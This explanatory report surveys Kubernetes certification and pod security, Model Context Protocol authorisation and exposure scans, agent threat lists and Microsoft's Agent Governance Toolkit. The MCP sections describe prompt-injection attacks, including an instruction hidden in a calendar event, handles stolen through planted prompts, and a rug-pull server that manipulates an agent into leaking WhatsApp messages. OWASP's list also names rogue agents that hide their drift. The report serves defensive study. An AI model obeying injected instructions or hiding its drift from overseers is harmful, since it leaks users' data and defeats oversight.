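Google engineers released Kubernetes in 2014, drawing on Borg, the system that ran Google's own services. In July 2015 Google gave the project to the newly formed Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which let Google's rivals build on Kubernetes without depending on Google's goodwill. Docker Swarm and Apache Mesos did similar work at the time, but by the end of 2017 Microsoft, Amazon and Docker itself had all announced Kubernetes products.

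The foundation now hosts 231 projects (CNCF, 2026). Kubernetes has also become common for AI. In *Kubernetes Is Strengthening its Position as the AI Platform of Choice*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) cites a CNCF survey in which 66% of organisations that host generative models used Kubernetes to run them. His conclusion that a majority of AI users depend on Kubernetes goes further than the survey, because many companies rent a model from someone else rather than hosting one.

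### The test and the name

Once every cloud provider sold its own version of Kubernetes, the versions could have drifted apart until an application written for one failed on another. CNCF launched the Certified Kubernetes programme in November 2017 to prevent this. Certification works as follows:

1. The vendor runs a public test suite on its own product, using a free program such as Sonobuoy or Hydrophone.
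2. It sends CNCF four files, two of which the test program generates.
3. CNCF reviews the results and accepts or rejects them.
4. The vendor may then use the Certified Kubernetes logo and a combined name such as "XYZ Kubernetes".
5. The vendor recertifies every year on a current or recent version.

The conformance suite for Kubernetes 1.34 has 424 tests, according to *How I Contributed to the CNCF Kubernetes Conformance Program*, written by a contributor who submitted results for the installer Kubespray. Each test performs an operation on a running cluster and checks whether Kubernetes behaves as it should. SIG Architecture, the group of contributors that oversees the project's design, decides what counts as conformant, as Kubernetes (2017) explained before the programme's launch. Vendors test their own products, but a customer or competitor can run the same suite on the same product, so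 a false result would be easy to expose.

The penalty comes from trademark law. The open-source licence lets anyone sell the Kubernetes code, but it does not cover the name. Under CNCF's terms, a product qualifies once it passes the self-tests and CNCF accepts the results. CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Form* then commits the vendor to keep the product conformant with later versions or stop using the marks. A court could enforce that commitment, so the programme ultimately relies on law, although no legislature wrote the tests or required anyone to take them.

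Vendors joined quickly. Kubernetes (2017) reports that the first round certified offerings from 32 vendors. CNCF's *New initiative targets cloud native AI portability and reliability across environments* (2025) reports more than 100 certified distributions and platforms. One vendor can certify several products, so the two figures don't measure growth exactly, but the later one includes every major cloud.

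Large buyers have since begun to require the certificate. NVIDIA's *Kubernetes As a Service (KaaS) Requirements*, written for companies that run AI clouds, specifies "Official CNCF-certified versions only; no proprietary forks." It also calls for them to offer each new minor version within four to six weeks of its release.

A private scheme has done for compatibility what one might otherwise ask a regulator to do. It covered most of the market without a public rule, and it reached reluctant vendors because they could not easily sell "Kubernetes" under another name. Vendors also had a commercial motive to comply, since customers notice within days if their applications don't run.

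The conformance test largely leaves out security. According to CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance*, it is meant to ensure that each vendor's version supports the required programming interfaces, so that customers can move between vendors. The test suite excludes optional features, including several important protections. A cluster can pass even if it ignores network policies, the rules that control which pods may communicate with each other, because enforcing them depends on the networking plug-in. It can also pass if it lets any container run as root, the administrator account with full privileges.

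Strict defaults can even interfere with conformance testing. Red Hat's OpenShift, a certified product, restricts containers by default, and its published instructions for running the conformance tests have included a step to loosen those restrictions first.

### From PodSecurityPolicy to Pod Security Standards

The developers of Kubernetes made early versions easy to start and left much of the work of securing them to the operator. Anyone who could create a pod could run it as root and give it access to the host machine's files. All pods could reach each other over the network, and they still can unless someone writes a policy restricting them. In February 2018 the security company RedLock reported that Tesla had left a Kubernetes console without a password, and that intruders were using Tesla's cloud account to mine cryptocurrency.

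Kubernetes added PodSecurityPolicy in 2016 to let administrators forbid dangerous pod settings, but it was hard to use. Whether a policy applied depended on the permissions of the user or the pod's account, and people often got this wrong. Switching the feature on before writing any policies blocked every new pod, so the project could never enable it by default.

The replacement has two parts. The Pod Security Standards define three levels:

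| Level | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Privileged | Everything |
| Baseline | Ordinary pods, but no known routes to control of the host, such as privileged containers or mounted host files |
| Restricted | Only pods that also follow current hardening advice, such as not running as root |

Pod Security Admission, which is built into every current Kubernetes cluster, applies a security level to each namespace (a named section of a cluster). It can block pods that break the level's rules, warn the user or just record the breach. However, a namespace without a label gets the Privileged level, which blocks nothing.

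This control also made its way from a community project into government rules, with some awkward timing:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Kubernetes adds PodSecurityPolicy, adapted from a feature of OpenShift |
| April 2021 | Kubernetes marks it for removal. In the same month the US Defense Department publishes a Kubernetes configuration guide that requires a pod security policy |
| August 2021 | The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publish a hardening guide that recommends it |
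| March 2022 | NSA and CISA revise the guide and point readers to Pod Security Admission |
| August 2022 | Kubernetes 1.25 removes PodSecurityPolicy and declares the replacement stable |

The Defense Department's guide is one of the Security Technical Implementation Guides that department policy requires its systems to follow. Later releases specify Pod Security Admission instead. A volunteer project's design thus became mandatory for part of the US government within about five years, just as the project was abandoning it. A rule that stated the required result, such as "no container may run as root without a recorded reason", would still have applied after the change.

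The NSA and CISA guide is only advice for everyone else. It recommends that operators scan containers for flaws, run them with as few privileges as possible, separate networks, encrypt traffic, keep logs and install updates promptly. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, has published a more detailed benchmark since 2017. It lists well over a hundred settings, most with instructions for checking and correcting the current value, and Aqua Security's free program kube-bench automates many of the checks. Auditors like the benchmark because each item has a pass or fail answer.

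The three security levels cannot express a company's own rules, such as "run only software from our registry", so many operators use a policy engine for those. Open Policy Agent, which became a CNCF project in 2018, is the best-known example, and Gatekeeper is the add-on that connects it to Kubernetes. Kubernetes sends each request for a new pod to Gatekeeper, which checks it before the pod starts. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit applies the same idea to agents' actions.

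A newly installed Gatekeeper has no rules, so it blocks nothing. Kubernetes' *SIG Architecture* page now lists a subproject for policies that the Kubernetes project publishes. These could save operators from writing their own, though operators would still have to install them.

### How operators configure real clusters

In May 2022 the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for exposed machines, sent a simple request to every Kubernetes control server it could find on public addresses. Of roughly 450,000 servers, about 380,000 (84%) responded. Their operators had left them open to the whole internet, which the NSA and CISA guide advises against. A response does not mean that a stranger could take control of the server, because Kubernetes returns its version to anyone by default.

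Wiz reported in 2023 that only about 9% of the clusters it examined used network policies, which the guide also recommends. Wiz sells cloud security and sampled its own customers. They are probably more careful than average, so the share among all clusters may have been even lower.

*GenKubeSec* (2024) cites a check of 10,000 clusters that found at least one misconfiguration in every cluster and a high-severity one in 65%. Scanners test for dozens of settings and hardly anybody gets every one right, so the first figure is not very informative. The 65% is more worrying, although it depends on what the scanner's makers classed as severe.

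Other researchers have studied manifests, which are easier to obtain than access to live clusters. *The Kubernetes Security Landscape* (2024) summarises two such studies of open-source projects. In the first, unencrypted web connections made up 58% of the security misconfigurations, passwords and keys written into the file 16%, and missing security contexts (the part of a manifest that limits a container's privileges) 10%. These are shares of the misconfigurations found, so they don't show how many manifests had one. The second study examined 5,193 code changes in 38 repositories, and nine of those repositories still had at least one publicly visible security defect.

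Experience prevents only some of these mistakes. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) classified 2,662 problems that developers had raised on the question site Stack Overflow. It found that as projects moved from an early stage to a stable one, some operational faults became rarer, but critical security faults often persisted or came back.

Reporting specific faults seems to work better than publishing general advice. Almost four years after NSA and CISA published their advice on separating networks, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Inside Job*, found 634 network misconfigurations that could help an intruder move between parts of a cluster. Their reports to the organisations concerned led to fixes in more than thirty applications.

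None of this research compares clusters before and after the guidance appeared, so it can't show that the guidance had no effect. It does show that a great many clusters were still badly configured despite free, official and widely known advice, whereas nearly every major vendor joined the conformance programme.

CNCF could in principle also use the trademark to improve security, such as by certifying only products that apply the Baseline level unless the customer opts out. That would reach careless customers, who tend to keep the default settings. But it would also break applications that rely on looser settings, and the certificate is meant as a promise that applications will keep working. Many of the people who write the tests work for the vendors who would receive the complaints.

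Certification does not cover the upkeep of popular add-ons either. A large share of clusters depended on Ingress NGINX, which directs outside traffic into a cluster. For years one or two people maintained it in their spare time. In November 2025 the Kubernetes project announced that it would stop issuing fixes, including security fixes, in March 2026, because nobody had come forward to take over. The companies that relied on it had to pay to switch to something else.

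### AI conformance

CNCF has extended the conformance model to AI. Kuo (2025) announced the first mandatory requirements in *Published* in September 2025, and the Kubernetes AI Conformance programme formally opened that November. TechTarget's *CNCF Kubernetes AI program faces scrutiny from IT analysts* reported doubts at the launch about how fully one major AI company was taking part. According to CNCF (2026), the number of certified platforms had grown from 18 to 31 by March 2026.

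A platform must be Certified Kubernetes before it can apply. Most of the other requirements concern accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. For example, Google's *Kubernetes goes AI-First* (2026) explains that a conformant cluster must be able to add or remove copies of a program depending on how busy these chips are, and must report the chips' performance in a standard way. The requirements for version 1.35 added fast communication between pods and support for splitting a model's work across machines.

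The checking is weaker than in the original programme. According to CNCF's *Kubernetes AI Conformance*, most submissions are a completed checklist with links to public evidence, and CNCF usually reviews them within ten business days. A certificate lasts a year. The evidence can be quite modest. For example, k0s' *Kubernetes AI conformance* documents tests on a cluster of two machines, one of which had an Nvidia chip.

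CNCF planned to introduce automated tests during 2026. Its chief technology officer praised "rigorous, automated verification" in the March announcement, but the same announcement listed automated testing as future work. In September, Cozystack (2026), a maker of cloud software, reported that it met all twelve requirements. It too had used a self-assessment, which CNCF had accepted.

One requirement does concern security. *AI Conformant Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) clusters* (Sabbour and Zhang, 2025) states that a platform must isolate containers' access to accelerators, so that one customer's job cannot interfere with another's. This matters on shared machines, but it does not limit what an agent does with its passwords, network connection or tools.

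CNCF's announcement went much further, claiming that the programme creates a safe space for agents "without the chance of escaping their assigned limits". No sandbox can rule out escape. The three new requirements named in the announcement all concern networking and running models, and the programme was still seeking volunteers on its own page to help identify requirements for agents. AI conformance currently tests function and includes only one narrow security item.

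Both certificates also cover only the platform. Kubernetes' *Announcing the Workload Conformance Working Group* (2026) says that nothing comparable exists for the applications that run on it. The new group will write a standard for how applications behave, mainly so that operators don't have to check each one by hand before maintenance or an upgrade. An agent could meet that standard and still have far too much access.

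### Agent Sandbox

Agents fit Kubernetes rather badly. Kubernetes works best with many identical copies of a program that can be replaced at any moment, while an agent working on a long task has its own files and history. An agent also spends much of its time waiting, up to 95% of an interactive session according to Ibryam (2026) in *Where Kubernetes falls short for AI agents*. It may also write code and run it before any person has read it.

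The Kubernetes project's Agent Sandbox gives each agent a single pod with a fixed identity and storage that survives a restart, and it can pause the pod and resume it later. It can also keep a pool of pods ready, so a new agent does not have to wait for one to start. The version was 1.0.2 in late November 2026, according to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* documentation. Google Cloud offers Agent Sandbox as a finished product on its own Kubernetes service.

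Despite its name, Agent Sandbox manages pods but relies on other programs to isolate them, chiefly gVisor and Kata Containers. With gVisor, the agent's code runs on a substitute kernel, which handles most requests without passing them to the real one. Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Either makes it much harder for hostile code to break out of the pod.

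But as with Pod Security Admission, somebody has to turn the protection on, in this case by installing one of them and selecting it. Although the documentation calls strong isolation crucial for running untrusted code, its first example selects neither, so someone who copies it onto a typical cluster gets an ordinary container that shares the machine's kernel.

Even strong isolation protects only the machine and its other users from the agent's code. Like a policy engine, it does not stop an attack that uses only permitted tools.

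In November 2026, Bradstock (2026) announced in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* that Google was donating gVisor and Agent Substrate to CNCF. Agent Substrate saves idle agents to storage so that other agents can use their machines. Both projects entered the CNCF Sandbox, which is the foundation's entry stage for experimental projects and is unrelated to code isolation. Neutral ownership may encourage Google's competitors to adopt them, as it did with Kubernetes. Under the published AI conformance requirements, platforms do not have to provide gVisor or anything like it.

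Even a conformance test for agent isolation would leave a gap, because the trademark gives CNCF leverage only over companies that sell Kubernetes. A bank or hospital that deploys an agent on a certified cluster sells nothing under the Kubernetes name, so CNCF can't put pressure on it by withholding the trademark. If the agent harms someone, the cluster's certificate remains valid, and the Kubernetes licence, like Microsoft's, disclaims liability.

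## The Model Context Protocol and the threat lists built around it

Anyone can put a program on the internet and call it an MCP server without getting a certificate. The protocol's maintainers run a conformance test on the development kits but not on what people build with them. Model Context Protocol reports, for example, that its Ruby kit passed every test. Researchers have scanned thousands of servers to see how many use the protections the protocol offers.

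### From one desktop application to a foundation

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP originally connected one application, such as Claude Desktop, to a server program on the same computer. A login adds little protection in that setup because nobody else can reach the server. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google followed soon afterwards. Developers began to put servers on the public internet, where strangers can reach them.

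In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation. TechInformed describes the foundation as a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block started within the Linux Foundation. The donation gave MCP a neutral owner, as Google's donation of Kubernetes had done for that project, but the same maintainers still decide what goes into the specification. Anyone may propose a change, but the proposal then needs a sponsor. Many contributors work for companies that build both clients and servers. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Cloudflare and Anthropic among the participants in one working group on how servers describe their tools.

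The US National Security Agency also regards MCP as the de facto standard, but warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that the protocol has spread faster than its security model has developed.

### How a client gets permission

The host is the application that runs the agent, such as a coding assistant. It contains the MCP client, which can connect to a server in two ways. With the "stdio" transport, the host starts the server as a program on the user's machine and exchanges text with it directly. With HTTP, the server usually runs elsewhere, and anyone who knows its address can send it requests unless it requires authentication.

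For servers that demand such proof, MCP uses OAuth, the system behind "log in with Google" buttons. Suppose an agent needs to read a user's calendar:

1. The client sends a request to the calendar server. The server refuses it and names the authorisation server that issues its tokens.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server, preferably by pointing to a small file on the web that describes it.
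3. The client invents a one-time secret and sends a hash of it, together with the address of the calendar server.
4. The user logs in and approves, and the authorisation server sends back a short code.
5. The client checks which authorisation server the code came from, then trades the code and the original secret for a token.
6. The client attaches the token to each later request, and the calendar server checks that the token names it as the recipient.

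A thief who intercepts the code cannot use it without the secret. The recipient check stops a malicious server from collecting a token and using it on somebody else's server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from forwarding the client's token to a service behind it. The server must obtain a separate token for that service.

A proper login doesn't limit an agent to what its task requires. The NSA gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which users gave blanket access to their code. A malicious or compromised tool could then use a valid token to read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one.

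### What the specification requires

| Status in the July 2026 specification | Protections |
|---|---|
| Required | Servers validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients distrust a tool's annotations unless they trust the server. |
| Required of those who follow the authorisation rules | Encrypted connections, the one-time secret, tokens that work for one server only, no forwarding of tokens |
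| Recommended | A person who can refuse any tool call, confirmation of sensitive operations, a view of the inputs before the client sends them, checks on results, time limits, logs |
| Left to the host application | Which servers to trust, how to isolate them, and what to do about tools that are dangerous in combination |

Authorisation is optional. Model Context Protocol (2025), the previous version, labels it "OPTIONAL", and the Model Context Protocol changelog for July 2026 contains no entry that makes it compulsory. The current text even includes advice for servers that have no login. This fits awkwardly with the duty to control access, but the two rules are compatible because a public weather service needs no login, while a payroll system does. However, the operator decides which kind of server it is running, and an operator in a hurry may not consider the question at all.

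The rules on authorisation have also changed with every version. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that the protocol had no such rules in November 2024, adopted OAuth in March 2025, tied each token to a single server that June, and added a new way for clients to identify themselves that November. The July 2026 version added the check on where a code came from. An old server may keep working without any of these changes, and Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

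Tool annotations show why the host is responsible for so much. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it. A client might skip confirmation for a tool labeled read-only. If the hints are missing, the client should assume the worst, but many servers omit them and clients vary in how strictly they apply this default. A dishonest server can also label a tool read-only and have it delete files. The maintainers say that annotations don't enforce anything, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox.

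Even accurate annotations would not show the danger that arises when a user combines tools. The maintainers cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. In one demonstration, researchers hid an instruction in a calendar event's description. The agent read it through a calendar server and acted on it through another tool that could run code. Neither server alone had everything the attack needed, so only the host could have detected the combination. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that removes some of the risk, and about 17% of its users had switched it on.

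The July revision may have moved more of the security work to server operators. A server that must remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model a "handle", a piece of text that identifies the basket. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that anyone who can read or plant a handle through prompt injection holds a valid credential. That is too strong for a server that has a login and follows the specification's advice to check on every call that the user is allowed to access the basket. But the advice is non-binding, and on a server without a login the handle is the only protection.

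### What scans of live servers found

Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, found roughly 1,000 servers open to anyone, one of the most quoted figures. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reported it the day it was published in December 2025. Cruz explains the method in *It's 2 AM*. Bitsight knows of hundreds of millions of web addresses, too many to test, so it picked those with "mcp" in the name or with technical headers that suggested an MCP server. It sent the protocol's opening message to the three most likely paths on each, and counted only servers that replied and then listed their tools without requiring authorisation.

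Some of the open servers were harmless because they served public documentation. Others listed tools to run commands inside a Kubernetes cluster, send WhatsApp messages in bulk or execute any shell command a caller supplied. Bitsight inferred this from the tool lists and did not try the tools. The figure is a count without a total, so it doesn't show what share of servers lacked protection. It is also probably low, because the scan missed servers at unusual addresses and inside company networks.

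Zhou and colleagues measured the share of live MCP servers that require no authentication. They took 28,715 candidates from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each the MCP greeting and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed password or key. In a random sample of 100, all but one were MCP servers. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, with more than 5,000 records of names, addresses and telephone numbers.

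Servers with OAuth had problems too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them in depth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. Out of 2,428 servers, these were the ones the team could register with and log in to. The team had to leave out 316 servers behind strict corporate access rules, so the result is weak evidence about the best-defended servers.

A later study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), gives a much worse impression. It confirmed 640 servers in July 2026, actively tested 414 and reported that 91.8% of those lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%, counting servers that use a fixed key instead of OAuth. Servers that don't require authentication are easier to test, which probably explains some of the gap. The tests found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including ways to tamper with databases. Of the servers that were up in one scan,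 41.6% were offline three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign of hasty deployment without security review, though some may have been only experiments.

Counts of MCP servers are no more reliable. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April and more than 21,000 on 6 May. Censys began scanning only on 24 April, so much of the increase must come from finding services that were already online.

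Another much-quoted figure, from a scan by the company BlueRock Security in early 2026, is that 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers are open to server-side request forgery (SSRF). In this attack, someone gives a server a web address to fetch that points to a machine on the server's internal network, which outsiders can't reach. On a cloud computer, one such address returns login credentials. securityhorror's *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) links the figure to a demonstration in which BlueRock obtained Amazon cloud keys through MarkItDown, a Microsoft tool that converts documents to text.

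BlueRock demonstrated the attack on MarkItDown and called the other servers potentially vulnerable. CloudSEK and many others repeat the number without the word "potentially". The word matters because a scanner may flag any tool that fetches web addresses, even if its operator has blocked internal ones. For *Hunt Them All*, Trend Micro used AI to search more than 19,000 repositories of MCP server code and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable. It estimated that between 3.1% and 8.6% of the repositories had an exploitable flaw of any kind. These figures don't refute BlueRock's, because they describe code in repositories rather than running servers, but they make 36.7% look more like an upper limit than an estimate.

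According to the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, Google, JPMorgan and a French government agency all had to fix SSRF flaws in their MCP servers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*). Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* found servers without authentication at Fortune 500 companies. These companies have security departments and could have followed the recommendations.

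### The dispute over design

In April 2026 the security company OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which attributes the vulnerabilities it describes to the protocol itself. With the stdio transport, a configuration entry specifies the command the host runs to start a server, and the official development kits run whatever command they receive. OX found applications that let outsiders influence that entry, through a web form or a prompt injection, and so run their own commands. OX ran commands this way on six live platforms and reported flaws in well-known products, including LiteLLM. It estimates that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable.

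OX wanted Anthropic to change the development kits to start only approved commands, but Anthropic declined. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, it replied that the existing behaviour was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and a secure default. LangChain, which makes a popular agent framework, said that application developers have to check untrusted input. The maintainers of FastMCP, another toolkit, said they did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability.

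Anthropic is right that the purpose of stdio is to start a local program. If an application lets a stranger choose that program, the flaw is in the application, and LiteLLM fixed its flaw without any change to the protocol. OX's proposed remedy would have been incomplete, because one of the flaws OX lists lets an attacker get around an approved-command list by passing malicious arguments to a permitted program.

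OX has the better argument about effort. A change in the kits would have protected both careful and careless developers. Instead, OX had to make more than 30 separate disclosures to get individual projects repaired, and several projects had not issued a fix when OX published. Anthropic's position leaves security to thousands of developers, many of whom will never read the exchange.

The same disagreement returned in September over a different feature. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an OX test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A malicious server asked to read a harmless file, and the user clicked "always allow". The server then requested a file that typically holds passwords and received it without a further prompt to the user. According to OX's summary, Anthropic replied that always-allow works as documented and that the model's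 ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. That position is consistent, but it means a user can remove the recommended human check with one click.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have since formalised this approach in a security policy. It lists behaviours that they consider intentional and will not accept as vulnerabilities, so people who report flaws can at least see which reports will be rejected. The NSA takes a position between the two camps, asking for both more rigour from developers and clearer specifications. It lists matters that the protocol leaves open, including how long tokens last, what a log must contain and how to tie a session to a person.

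### Threat lists

If the protocol leaves so much to developers, they need to know what can go wrong. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications is the most prominent attempt to tell them:

| Entry | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | A web page redirects the agent to a new task |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool to delete the wrong data |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with more authority than its task needs |
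| ASI04 | Supply-chain vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a library or an MCP server |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that an attacker supplied |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False information stays in the agent's memory |
| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents | One agent impersonates another |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads through many |
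| ASI09 | Exploitation of human trust | A persuasive explanation gets a person to approve a bad action |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent drifts from its purpose and hides it |

The OWASP list is useful for training and for finding gaps in a design, but less useful as a test. A tester can check whether an agent has a login but can't confirm that it is safe from "goal hijack", because no known defence stops every prompt injection. Microsoft advertises that its Agent Governance Toolkit addresses all ten risks, but OWASP has no procedure for verifying such claims.

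SAF-MCP goes into more detail. Its contributors modelled it on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that many security teams already use. OpenSSF gives the example of SAFE-T1201, the "rug pull", in which a server behaves well until the user has approved it and then changes. The NSA describes such a case, in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server had a harmless tool description at installation, but after its second use it switched to a hostile one that manipulated the agent into handing over the user's WhatsApp messages.

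MCP allows this because a server's list of tools may legitimately change. The server should notify interested clients when that happens, but a client doesn't have to ask the user for approval again. The obvious defence is for the client to store a hash of the tool's name, description and input format when the user approves it, and to recompute the hash whenever it fetches the list. If the hash has changed, the client blocks the tool until the user has looked at the new version. This would have caught the WhatsApp attack, but it would not catch a remote server that keeps a tool's description and changes only the code behind it.

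A security team can then map the defence to the control catalogue it must already follow. For US federal systems, that is NIST's SP 800-53. The nearest entries are CM-3, under which an organisation reviews and approves changes to its systems, and SI-7, under which it detects unauthorised changes to software and information. CM-3 is an imperfect fit because it is written for changes the organisation makes, while in a rug pull an outsider makes the change. The mapping still turns a vague worry about MCP into something an auditor can check, namely whether the client refuses a tool whose description has changed.

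### Too many lists

A server that doesn't properly check who is calling falls under MCP-T1 in the MCP threat catalogue from CoSAI, an industry coalition. Missing authentication is MCP08 in the "MCP Security Top 10" that Padilla used, and the nearest entry in OWASP's list of agent risks is ASI03. A supplier that claims to cover one list may well cover the others, but its customer has to check that by hand.

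On 21 April 2026, several of the organisations behind these lists met in Arlington, Virginia, and formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). According to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), the founders were OWASP, CoSAI, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and SANS, which trains security staff. OpenSSF, the host of SAF-MCP, joined later. The members plan to agree on what words such as "safety" and "risk" mean, and say they do not want to write another framework. OWASP has contributed a taxonomy that links matching terms and controls in different documents.

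It is unclear how much harm the fragmentation does. OWASP's *MOSAIC* describes teams that combine incompatible approaches or give up and "rely on hope". SANS's announcement cites a survey in which 27% of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their staff's skills, but a shortage of skills is a different problem from confusion over ten frameworks. Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) said that working groups would start immediately with terminology. A common vocabulary would help anyone who later writes a contract or a regulation around these lists, though MOSAIC itself can't require deployers to read them.

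### How the payment-card industry turned a list into a rule

OWASP published its first Top 10 of web application risks in 2003 to raise awareness. In December 2004 the major card companies issued a common security standard, PCI DSS, for every business that handles card data. Its requirement on web software referred developers to OWASP and listed ten kinds of flaw that closely matched OWASP's list. Within about two years, a list written by volunteers had become part of a rule for businesses around the world without a vote in any legislature.

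PCI DSS is enforced through contracts. A shop that wants to take cards needs an agreement with a bank, which has its own agreement with the card networks. The networks can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the shop, and the shop can ultimately lose the ability to take cards. Large merchants have an assessor inspect them every year, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. In 2009 Nevada wrote compliance with PCI DSS into state law for businesses that accept cards.

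The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) had to add a good deal to the OWASP list to make it usable. It included testing procedures for each flaw and required merchants either to review their public web applications or to put a protective filter in front of them. It also addressed the problem of a rule outliving the feature it names, which the US Defense Department later faced with Kubernetes. The 2008 version told merchants to use the current OWASP guide whenever OWASP updated it, and version 4.0, from 2022, uses its own broader categories of attack. OWASP itself recommends a different document for testing, the Application Security Verification Standard.

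Compliance with the card standard did not guarantee security. Heartland Payment Systems, a large card processor, disclosed in January 2009 that criminals had stolen data on what prosecutors later put at about 130 million cards. They got in through SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Both OWASP's list and the card standard covered injection flaws, and an assessor had found Heartland compliant in 2008. After the disclosure, Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors, and Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued the affected Visa cards. The contracts could not prevent the theft, but they gave the banks a way to seek compensation, which a threat list alone could not provide.

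AI agents have no counterpart to the card networks. A company can deploy an agent with an open-source framework and a model it runs itself, and no single contract connects the company to everyone its agent might harm. The makers of popular MCP clients come closest, since they could block connections to remote servers that don't require a login, or warn the user, as web browsers do with unencrypted sites. Registries that list MCP servers could reject those that fail a basic check, as Maven Central rejects unsigned packages. When OX Security submitted a malicious test entry to eleven registries, nine accepted it.

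## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

The MCP specification recommends that clients confirm sensitive operations with the user, show what they are about to send and check what comes back. Microsoft points out that most MCP development kits leave these steps to the host application by default. On 2 April 2026 the company released the Agent Governance Toolkit, free software that developers can add to an agent to carry out such checks. Its central part is a policy engine. The toolkit also covers ordinary APIs and messages between agents, so it is useful for agents that don't use MCP.

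### How the toolkit handles an action

In most agent frameworks, the model picks a tool and the framework runs it. The toolkit adds several steps in between:

1. An adapter catches the call before the tool runs.
2. The toolkit identifies the agent that made the call.
3. The policy engine compares the tool's name and inputs with the written rules.
4. The engine allows the call, blocks it or holds it until a person approves.
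5. The toolkit records the call and the decision in a log.

Operators write the rules in YAML, a text format for settings, or in Rego or Cedar, two languages for access rules. Because the rules are in separate files, a security team can review them without reading the agent's code. Operators also choose in advance what happens when rules conflict over the same call. One setting blocks the call if any rule denies it, and another allows the call if any rule allows it. The second is risky because a single broad permission overrides every prohibition.

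According to Microsoft's engineering blog, the toolkit lets each agent prove its identity with a cryptographic key, so another agent can't easily impersonate it. Each agent's identity record names a human sponsor and lists what the agent may do. An agent that delegates a task can pass on some of its own permissions but none that it lacks, which addresses one of the problems that make least privilege hard for agents.

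An agent also has a trust score from 0 to 1,000. The score places it in one of four privilege levels, which the toolkit calls rings:

| Ring | Trust score | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 or more | Everything, including changes to the policies |
| 1 | 700 to 899 | Coordination of other agents, more powerful tools |
| 2 | 400 to 699 | Ordinary tools within the agent's assigned task |
| 3 | Below 400 | Reading only, inside a sandbox |

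New agents start in ring 3 and work their way up. Violations lower an agent's score, as do long periods without recorded good behaviour. Operators can change the thresholds. The score reflects past conduct, so it offers little protection against prompt injection, in which a single message can redirect an agent with a perfect record.

An operator can require more than one person to approve sensitive actions. One of Microsoft's samples requires two approvals within 30 minutes before an agent deletes anything. Each log entry contains a hash that depends on the earlier entries, so if someone alters an old entry, the hashes no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, though, so an auditor would want a copy kept elsewhere.

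The kill switch terminates an agent immediately. The toolkit can also undo the finished steps of an interrupted task in reverse order, if the developer has supplied a way to undo each one. That works for a draft email but not for one the agent has already sent.

### A support agent with a refund tool

The toolkit includes five demonstrations, for banking, retail, healthcare, IT support and software deployment. The retail demonstration has rules against refund fraud, according to *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (2026) by Imran Siddique, who created the toolkit. The demonstrations can run without a live model, but then they show only what the rules do, not how a real model behaves.

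A simpler case is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a shop gives its support agent one tool that looks up orders and another that pays refunds, and writes these rules:

| Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Look up an order | Allow |
| Refund up to $100 | Allow |
| Refund more than $100 and up to $500 | Hold for a supervisor |
| Refund more than $500 | Block |
| Anything else | Block |

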